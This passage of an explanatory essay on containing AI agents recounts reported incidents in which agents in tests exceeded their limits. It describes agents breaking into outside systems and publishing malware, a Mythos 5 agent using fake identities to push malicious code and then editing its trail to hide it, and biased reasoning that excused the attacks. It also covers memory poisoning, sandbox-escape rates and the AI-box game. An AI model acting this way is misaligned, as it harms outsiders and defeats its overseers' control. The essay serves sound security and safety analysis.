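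In Gold's article, Ji proposes going further. For the riskiest tests, engineers might travel to a data centre and connect to the network there instead of through the cloud, and they should be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. This would remove many of the shared services that the agents exploited, but it would make large-scale testing slow and expensive, and it isn't practical for training runs that need to fetch web pages. OpenAI's cached service is a compromise, though it adds more software to the trusted computing base. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

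The next failure came within four weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on domain lookups and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Domain lookups were already a well-known way out of sandboxes. Like Artifactory, they are a supporting service that seems harmless because ordinary work depends on it. OpenAI responded much more firmly than in June, stopping the run and saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

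In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. As with the approved address in Claude Cowork, a network rule that allows a website usually covers its private files too, so the website's own access controls or a proxy that restricts individual requests must keep the agent out of them.

### Isolation that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during these runs. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, had supplied the test environments. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines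 online. Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run by Irregular, again because isolation was missing rather than because a model broke it.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the models had internet access, whereas AISI allowed it deliberately in its live-internet test the same summer. Miner, who writes for people who run school computer systems, distinguishes a description, such as a supplier's assurance that a tool is offline, from a configuration, such as a firewall rule. The sentence in Anthropic's prompt was only a description. It was also false, which made it worse than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the game.

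In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the company's systems were real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to find money for a phone number to sign up for email before it found a free email service. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to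 get further into the company's systems.

The remaining model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it detected that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic judged all this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed something false, arguably with good reason, and the most recent one, an internal model, had stopped when it learned the truth. Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation in September, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts with different evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model continued its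 attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Opus 4.7 is a partial exception, because it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The original prompts hadn't specified which systems were in scope, so a clear rule might have prevented some of the harm.

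In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three July cases. The cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. This is a good reason to withhold an agent's explanations from the classifier that judges it, as auto mode does. None of these safeguards was running in the tests,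 and Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents regardless of how the models reasoned.

The July review had also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) explains that the report concerns the pace of Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of these incidents.

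| Case | What the developer assumed | What was true | What the model did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents could get packages but not reach the internet or each other | The package server could relay requests and messages | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week after the attack |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A filter on domain lookups kept the agent offline | The agent could get past the filter | Queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI, which stopped the run |
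| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | No internet access | Internet left open | Attacked a company with the target's name | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No internet access | Internet left open | Published malware that 15 systems ran | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the cause in July |
| Anthropic, internal model | No internet access | Internet left open | Broke into an unrelated company, then stopped | Anthropic, in its July review |
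| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | No internet access | Internet left open | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic, about seven months later |

Most of the victims did not notice the attacks. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusions, even though the models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Before September, neither developer stopped an attack on an outside organisation while it was under way. The fastest response came from PyPI, whose automatic security checks removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. The checks didn't depend on whether a person or a model had written the package, or on what the author believed about the internet.

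## Where is the principle hard to apply?

An environment can't block a request that the task requires, and software can't check whether an agent's advice is true. In these cases safety depends mostly on the model's compliance, and the environment can only make harm smaller, slower or easier to undo. In other cases, such as when an agent works on the open internet, a stronger boundary is possible, but it would reduce reliability, realism or convenience, which the owner may not want to give up.

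### Jobs that include the dangerous action

An agent that keeps a live service running has to restart it, change its settings and install new versions, and doing any of these badly can take the service down. Claude now routinely has this much access to Anthropic's internal services. Anthropic says a company gives up more by keeping agents away from such systems as the agents become more capable, and a great deal once an agent can do a team's work.

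Least privilege removes part of the risk. Much maintenance work is finding the fault, which requires only read permission, so a company can let one agent diagnose and another act on a short list of proposals. But the acting agent still needs the dangerous permission, and a rule about tools and arguments can't reliably distinguish a restart that fixes a fault from one that needlessly interrupts service to customers.

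A company can also limit how fast an agent uses a permission and how soon the effects become final. Suppose an agent maintains a web shop that runs on 20 servers. The restart software can refuse to restart a server until the previous one is working again. Even an agent that constantly restarted servers would then never take more than 5% of the shop's capacity offline. The table gives more such limits, with invented numbers.

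| Permission | Limit enforced outside the agent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restart servers | One at a time | Constant restarts and 5% less capacity |
| Change settings | One server for the first hour, with automatic reversal if errors rise | Faults that don't show up as errors |
| Delete stored data | Deletion becomes final after 48 hours | Deletions that nobody notices in time |
| Email customers | 50 messages an hour, each held for ten minutes | Up to 50 bad messages an hour if nobody looks |
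| Close the shop | A person confirms | Lost time in an emergency |

These limits work whatever the agent's reason for acting, but they help little against harm that nobody can reverse, such as a leaked customer record. They can also delay an urgent response. If attackers are copying the customer database, the right response may be to shut down every server at once, but a limit of one server every two minutes makes that take 40 minutes. The owner can provide an emergency switch, but has to give it either to the agent or to a person who may be asleep. If the agent holds it, only model compliance prevents a needless shutdown, though the owner can reverse one fairly quickly.

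### Rules that depend on meaning

Software can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is written in a formal language, in which every statement has a precise meaning. The policy usually also needs a fixed vocabulary of actions, such as system calls or the functions of a programming interface. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "do not share sensitive data" as an example of a rule that doesn't meet these requirements. When an agent asks to send an email, software can read the recipient, the text and the attachments, but none of these has a property called "sensitive". Whether the text is sensitive depends on whom it concerns, who will read it and why.

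A developer can try to replace the sentence with a rule that software can check, but each replacement either permits something the sentence forbids or forbids something it permits. A ban on mail to outside addresses also blocks the company's invoices. A filter for card numbers lets through the news that an office will close in March. Labelling the salary folder as secret comes closer, but the label doesn't specify who may see which salary. An employee may see her own and the payroll firm may see everyone's, but her colleagues may not see hers.

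The paper's term for avoiding both errors is mutual entailment, which means that the sentence and the formal policy must give the same decision in every state the system can reach. Because the sentence is ambiguous, no automated procedure can verify this with certainty.

The principle is hard to apply partly because a rule may depend on what data means, while the check happens at a level where that meaning isn't available. An operating system can control which files a browser writes, but it can't interpret cookies, so the browser has to control which cookies go to which site. Ordinary software has several such layers, and engineers can enforce each rule at the layer that has the relevant information. An agent turns a sentence directly into tool calls, often with no layer in between where a rule about meaning could be enforced.

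A model can read the sentence and write the policy, but software will then enforce the model's mistakes as exactly as the rest of the policy. An attacker who can influence the text from which the model writes the policy could get a policy that allows the attack, and then wouldn't need to make the agent break it. A second model could check the draft, but it would have to interpret the same ambiguous sentence and could make the same mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that existing systems typically use a model for the translation and don't validate the result.

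People also leave gaps when they write lists of prohibitions. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions barred steps like logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

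A proxy that blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip without needing a rule about homicide. It would also have broken sites that use the same kind of request for searches, but the case shows that a coarse rule is sometimes enough. The best available answer is to enforce coarse rules and leave only the finer decisions to a model. People can define the terms a policy uses, for example by listing the sensitive folders and the trusted sites. A model can then draft a policy for the task before it reads anything untrusted, and software can reject any draft that grants more than a fixed maximum set of permissions.

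Christodorescu and colleagues suggest policy languages in which software can calculate how an added rule changes an agent's total permissions. They also point to SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. Those records don't depend on how the assistant interpreted the command, so they can expose its mistake.

The agent is still free to act within the fixed maximum. An agent with permission to write to customers decides whether a fact about one customer belongs in a letter to another. Preventing a wrong disclosure depends mostly on the model's compliance, and a cap on recipients or a delay before sending can only reduce the number of people a mistake affects.

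### Work on the open internet

In AISI's live-internet test of July 2026, some agents used their access against strangers. The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, using seven models and 122 runs (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had allowed internet access to match a human attacker's conditions, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out.

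AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also tried to get people or their AI coding tools to run its code by sending them messages and files through an online transfer service.

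The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfiguration can't be the whole cause. OpenAI says Sol, too, was looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI is still uncertain how far the agents believed their actions were real.

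AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed an instruction not to use the internet against people. The safety of outsiders therefore depended on the models following an unstated rule. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July. Its general security monitoring raised an alert when data left through Tor, an anonymity network the agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

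AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it has resumed most of its evaluation work. It has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and changed how it designs tests. AISI now assumes that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limits in advance what the model could do.

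Even permission to read websites gives an agent more power than it seems to. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool during a test. It found a script on the server that returned any requested file, and used it to get the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let Claude run commands on the server, and Claude ran them to finish its calculation. Several other models used free link shorteners to get around URL length limits, which Anthropic had put on some of its web-fetching tools to block unwanted actions. After finding these cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

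The most complete answer so far is to train models in an imitation of the web, where an attack on a page harms nobody outside. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's October announcement that its frontier models would now train in an "offline world" of stored web content, where they can still practise browsing, searching and using applications.

OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. That leaves some evaluation that does need it, presumably because a stored site can't reproduce everything that real sites and the people behind them do in response to an agent. A copy of the web protects outsiders during training, but OpenAI's products also browse and use apps for customers, and they have to do so on real sites. OpenAI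 intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

A company deploying an agent can limit it to certain sites, block it from submitting anything on others, and cap its submissions per hour. These restrictions suit an agent that books travel with three airlines, but not one that researches whatever customers ask about. How that research agent treats strangers depends mainly on whether the model follows its instructions.

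### Code and advice that leave the sandbox

A coding agent's code is supposed to leave the sandbox. Once someone merges it, it runs with the permissions of the program it has joined, and any limits on the agent no longer apply to it. The agent in AISI's incident didn't need access to any user's computer. If the maintainer had approved the change, users would have installed it themselves, just as they install coding agents' legitimate work every day.

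The best answer is to treat the product as untrusted too. The agent can propose a change but not merge it. Automated tests then run the change in another sandbox, and a person reviews it. The company can then release it to, say, 1% of customers for a day. If the change crashes the program, 99% of customers never receive it. But this test will miss a flaw that does nothing for a week, or one that leaks data without causing an error. The company can reinstall the previous version once it discovers the leak, but it can't get the data back.

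Advice is harder to control than code because nobody has to merge it. If an agent wrongly tells an engineer that a database has a recent backup, the engineer may delete the original using her own permissions. The agent has taken no action that the sandbox could block, and software has no general way to check the claim. The company depends on the model being honest and competent. Any remaining limits have to be on the engineer's tools, such as a delay before deletion or a rule that two people must approve it. Those limits also reduce the harm from colleagues' bad advice.

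Messages to people are a little easier, because software can hold them back. Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. An outbox that held each submission for an hour would have given someone time to cancel it, but holding messages protects recipients only if someone checks them. The Philadelphia police received their false tip on 18 July, flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

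### People who are asked too often

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. The more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each one.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because they approved most of the plainly dangerous commands.

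The process sandbox cut requests by 84%, so a user who used to get 100 now gets 16. At the old approval rate, the user would have refused seven of the 100. If all seven are among the 16 that remain, the user now refuses nearly half of the requests and has good reason to read them. This is the most favourable case, because the sandbox probably also runs some commands that users used to refuse.

Experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This can be a sensible use of attention, but only if the user can tell from a stream of commands that the agent has gone off course. Anthropic expects this approach to work much less well when one person runs several agents, or when agents write more complicated commands.

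The maintainer in AISI's incident was better placed to review a request than a tired Claude Code user. Maintainers generally know their own project, and they can refuse a stranger's change without interrupting their own work, whereas a developer who refuses an agent's command has to find another way to finish the job. People should therefore have to make few decisions, and only about things they can judge, such as who will receive a payment.

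Anthropic put a fixed boundary around the agent in Claude Cowork so that users don't have to make most of these decisions. People can still make mistakes in setting up the protections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an administrator can write a policy that is too permissive and a developer can leave a bug in the reference monitor. An administrator decides once and has more time than a user, but a bad decision affects everyone in the company.

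A fixed boundary cannot settle every request. Auto mode passes many of the rest to a classifier, which wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses some dangerous ones. If a person or the classifier approves too much, the remaining protection is the model's own compliance and whatever the sandbox still blocks.

### The costs of isolation

Isolation can make a product less reliable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and also moved out local add-ons, which are programs on the user's computer that give Claude extra tools. Updates to the virtual machine broke software that the add-ons needed, and some add-ons had to reach databases on the host anyway. Administrators now decide which add-ons to allow. Each move fixed a practical problem by putting more software outside the virtual machine.

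Isolation also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Large companies often install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. From the host, Cowork looks like a single virtual machine process, so the software can't monitor what Claude does inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. That may be unacceptable to a bank whose rules require it to monitor every computer.

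OpenAI's need for monitoring made its training environments hard to isolate completely. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it kept a few connections to them for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents testing OpenAI's defences found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided this limited access. OpenAI has since patched them and tightened its network restrictions. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI still considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

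Developers can reduce this conflict by recording activity from places the agent doesn't control, such as the network proxy or the hypervisor. A logging service inside the environment can accept entries and return nothing. But the agent's actions still determine what many of the entries contain, so a log can carry information out of the environment. Records of files and connections also show what an agent did more clearly than why it did it.

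Physically separating a data centre from the internet would avoid many of these compromises. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He doubts the extra security would justify the cost. He may be right about routine training, which goes on constantly and in many places, but the cost is much lower for one unusually dangerous test that lasts a week.

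These drawbacks matter for safety because people turn off protections that keep them from getting their work done. For example, a developer who exempts a database driver from Claude Code's sandbox relies on the model to behave in whatever it does through that program.

### Influence that lasts beyond a session

In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but the messages stayed on GitHub after the run ended. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in its package server served the same purpose.

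An agent's memory can have the same effect. Users want an agent to remember that they prefer short reports or that a project has moved, and a planted instruction can be stored in the same place. The attack on ChatGPT's memories worked this way. An attacker who gets one sentence into memory doesn't need to reach the agent again, and later sessions can look normal.

The principle is also hard to apply when agents work in teams. A sub-agent can read untrusted pages for a main agent, much like the quarantined model in Willison's design. But Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust the sub-agent's report more than it would have trusted the page, because the report came from another agent on its team. The main agent may then be more likely to follow an instruction carried over from the page into the report.

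Labels can track content from an untrusted source into memory and reports, but over many sessions they tend to accumulate until almost everything is labeled untrusted. A simpler measure is to treat writing to memory as a sensitive action. Software can record each entry's source and date, set an expiry date, and hold back any entry that came from an untrusted source until someone approves it. Anthropic expects classifiers that inspect memory at the start of a session to become more common. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using signatures to confirm where some material came from, but adds that a signature doesn't make the material safe or correct.

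Recording the source of each memory also makes recovery easier. If a company discovers in June that a web page poisoned its agent's memory in May, it can delete everything that came from that page. Without a record of sources, it has to discard a month of memories. Neither repair undoes what the agent did during that month. An approved entry can also still mislead the agent. The model determines how the agent uses old information, within the limits set by the agent's permissions.

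### Environments that the developer doesn't control

A developer who offers a model only through its own service can inspect requests, slow down an account or close it. But a user who runs the agent on a personal computer can disable the sandbox and approve every command. The user, or the company that owns the computer, can also add a stronger boundary than the developer supplied. Securing the environment is therefore still possible, but it depends on someone who may know little about security.

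Control is also weaker when an agent uses a tool that someone else hosts. A company can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but a remote service can change after the company has approved it. Anthropic recommends running an unfamiliar tool on fake data first, so that a malicious one can do little damage. A service that passes this test may still behave differently later, so the company also has to limit the data and credentials it sends.

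The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has no control over the environment it runs in. Users choose the harness, the tools and the limits. Training is the only protection that comes with the model, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on the model's compliance, which a hostile user can weaken or remove by training the model further. A careful user can still run an open-weight model in an excellent sandbox, without sending any data to an outside provider.

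A developer can control who gets a model and when. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too large. It expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards matured and defenders strengthened critical systems. OpenAI staged access, releasing some of its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

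Staged access mostly gives defenders more time. OpenAI described the cyber capabilities of open-weight models from other companies as only a few months behind the frontier. If the gap is four months, defenders with early access have about that long to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can look for them with a model that has no access controls. A developer can withhold its own weights, but it can't stop others from publishing theirs or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

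The remaining limits on an agent are in the systems it tries to affect. AISI advises organisations to get the security basics right and to be cautious about code from outside. The maintainer and the member of the public stopped AISI's own agent in the same way.

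## Can any boundary hold against a model that is better at breaking software than its builders?

Nobody can guarantee that a boundary will hold against a model that finds flaws the boundary's builders can't. The builders can give the model less to attack and set up alarms for failed attempts. Recent models escape from badly configured containers most of the time. In a test reported in April 2026, one of the strongest models found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. But three months later, OpenAI's agents found a new flaw in the package server attached to their sandbox.

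### The case against boxes

Boundaries are software and can have undiscovered bugs. The model can escape through any bug it can reach, so the builders have to fix all of those. If the model is better at finding bugs, more work by the builders may only delay its escape. A boundary that held against last year's model can also fail against this year's, even if no one has changed it.

A model doesn't need to be hostile to break out. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, whose only aim is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in that game to run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can store. An AGI that did the same might find that the program running the game accepts even larger numbers, and look for a bug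 in that program. Exploiting that bug would let it run code on the server, and each escape would have raised its score. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked.

A model could also get out by persuading someone to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep a superhuman AI in sealed hardware with one text channel to its programmers. They said nothing it wrote could make them let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay them if they still refused at the end.

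The first gatekeeper stood to gain $10 and the second $20, and both released Yudkowsky. His later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, describes three more games, which he played after people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two. Other players have repeated the result, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such game.

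Yudkowsky's players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what worked, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A gatekeeper in a game has little to lose by letting the AI out, because there is no real AI. On the other hand, the persuader was only human. The games are good evidence against the claim that a determined person can always say no, but they don't show how often a real guard would give in.

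The rules also helped the AI's side, because one gatekeeper could release it alone and had to keep talking to it. A laboratory can require approval from a second person who has never spoken to the model, or leave out any release command. The open-source maintainer in AISI's incident had no duty to keep talking and refused the agent's change.

### From oracles to containers

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An Oracle can affect the world through its answers without leaving its box, for example if an engineer builds a machine it designed.

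According to Babcock and colleagues, a practical container for an AGI should block unintended channels in and out, keep the AGI from controlling its own logs, restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and keep separate experiments from communicating. OpenAI's research environment failed to do the last of these in 2026. Babcock and colleagues also pointed out that developers run tests to learn whether an AGI is dangerous, but if it is, running the test may be dangerous too.

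Some researchers have suggested that above some level of intelligence, an untrusted AGI shouldn't hold two-way conversations at all. An earlier proposal would have limited it to a few multiple-choice answers. Ten answers with four options each carry at most 20 bits, too few for a persuasive speech or for any harmful or useful program. A coding agent would therefore be useless under this restriction.

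Babcock and colleagues called such measures "heavy" containment and looked for lighter ones that would take about as much effort as using a software library. They thought light measures were enough for the AI research of 2016 but doubted they would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues went further in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) and argued that containment is impossible in principle. Their argument relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever.

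The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), that always determines whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T is harmless in itself, so HaltHarm harms people if T finishes and otherwise doesn't.
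4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof works, but the paper's title claims more than the proof supports. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control blocks its harmful actions *and* allows everything else. A machine in a locked room with no connections isn't "contained" in this sense, because the room also stops its harmless actions. The proof even depends on ordinary isolation. In step 3, they assume that T can't hurt anyone while it runs, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world.

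A time limit illustrates the difference between predicting what a program will do and restricting it. Nobody can write a program that predicts, for every program, whether it will finish, but an operating system can stop any program after 60 seconds without making that prediction. It will also stop a program that would have finished in 61. Similarly, cutting off the network prevents every program from sending data over it, including harmless data.

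The theorem does apply to software that tries to recognise harm in general. A classifier that had to judge every possible program would sometimes be wrong or fail to answer, however well its developers trained it. This is a reason to use classifiers inside a fixed restriction rather than as a substitute for one.

Alfonseca and colleagues also dismiss formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. They say it works only for highly restricted programs, and a superintelligence would not be one. But engineers can verify the boundary instead of the model, and they can make the boundary a small, restricted program. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though in practice the proof is hard and the boundary may have to include much more than that program.

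### How well models escape now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox computer and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. The sandbox was supposed to reach only a few approved services. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and it emailed the researcher. It then posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

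Escaping was the model's task, so the escape is evidence of its ability, not of disobedience. Only the publication was unwanted. The escape was also more limited than it may sound, because the model's own parameters were on a separate, better protected system, and Anthropic says it showed no ability to reach them or any internal service. Still, a connection meant for a few destinations gave it access to many more, and the same thing happened at OpenAI in July.

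Outside testers found an early version of Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping sandboxes through known flaws and configuration mistakes. In a harder test, it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound on its ability.

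The most detailed published escape rates come from Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They put each model in a container with a known weakness, deliberately added, and told it to escape and read a file on the host. The host was a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still confined. The 18 tasks ranged from careless settings to flaws in the Linux kernel, with five runs of each.

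| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

The last four percentages are calculated from the number of failures, assuming each model had 90 runs. The later models had 40 times as many tokens, so the table exaggerates how much better they are. The figure for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, since the paper gives 56% elsewhere. But Mythos Preview escaped at least once on every task, including the hardest, on which Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never succeeded.

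These rates measure how often a model escapes when there is a known hole, not how often a well-maintained container has one. Marchand and colleagues also left out escapes through the hypervisor and attempts to persuade staff. But their own setup suggests that even specialists often leave holes by accident. Models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended, some of which used default login details on the virtual machine.

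In all 14 runs in which Mythos Preview failed, the sandbox stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's destructive exploits. They count these runs as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. An escape attempt can therefore leave the agent worse off, if somebody investigates the crash instead of letting the sandbox restart automatically.

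A model can also score low because it declines to continue. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, worse than the older GPT-5, but in 92.3% of its failures it stopped before it ran out of tokens. A developer who judged the container's strength by that score would overestimate it, because the score also depends on the model's compliance.

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a minimum, with a container inside it. Many of their runs cost only about a dollar, so a determined attacker or an unsupervised agent could afford many attempts.

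### Giving the model less to attack

One reply to the objection is to shrink the trusted computing base. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a program in an ordinary container can send requests to much of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends minimal, purpose-built enforcement components, and treats the model as a possible attacker of every interface it can reach.

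OpenAI could, for example, replace its general-purpose package server with one that only serves files staff have already copied to it. The new server might still have bugs, but it would have no download feature for an agent to misuse and no internet connection over which to relay the agent's requests.

If the enforcing program is small enough, engineers can prove it correct. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that had about 8,700 lines of C code when researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the first proof in 2009. They wrote a precise specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, then used proof-checking software to show that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, no matter how skilled the attacker is.

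Later proofs show that, with suitable settings, the kernel stops a program from changing or reading data it has no permission to access. For some processors, they also show that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The proofs assume that the processor works as its mathematical model says, and that the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code are correct. They also assume that devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, restricted or trusted. They don't exclude leaks through timing, and they cover only certain processors and configurations. Hardware also doesn't always work as described. Babcock and colleagues mention Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets an ordinary computation corrupt data it has no access to.

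The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel, which on seL4 include device drivers, file systems and network services. A coding agent needs most of these. If OpenAI had run its package server on seL4, the kernel could have prevented the server from taking over other programs' memory, but the server would still have relayed the agents' requests because it had permission to use the network. Verification is therefore most useful for a boundary with few permitted connections, each with a simple purpose.

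Physical disconnection removes the network path and any bugs in it. Babcock and colleagues warn that it is harder than it sounds, because developers may create their own connections to get round a technical problem, and computers give off radio signals that someone nearby could pick up. Disconnection also doesn't protect the logs or the test hardware from the AGI. People still have to read the results, so it doesn't solve the gatekeeper problem.

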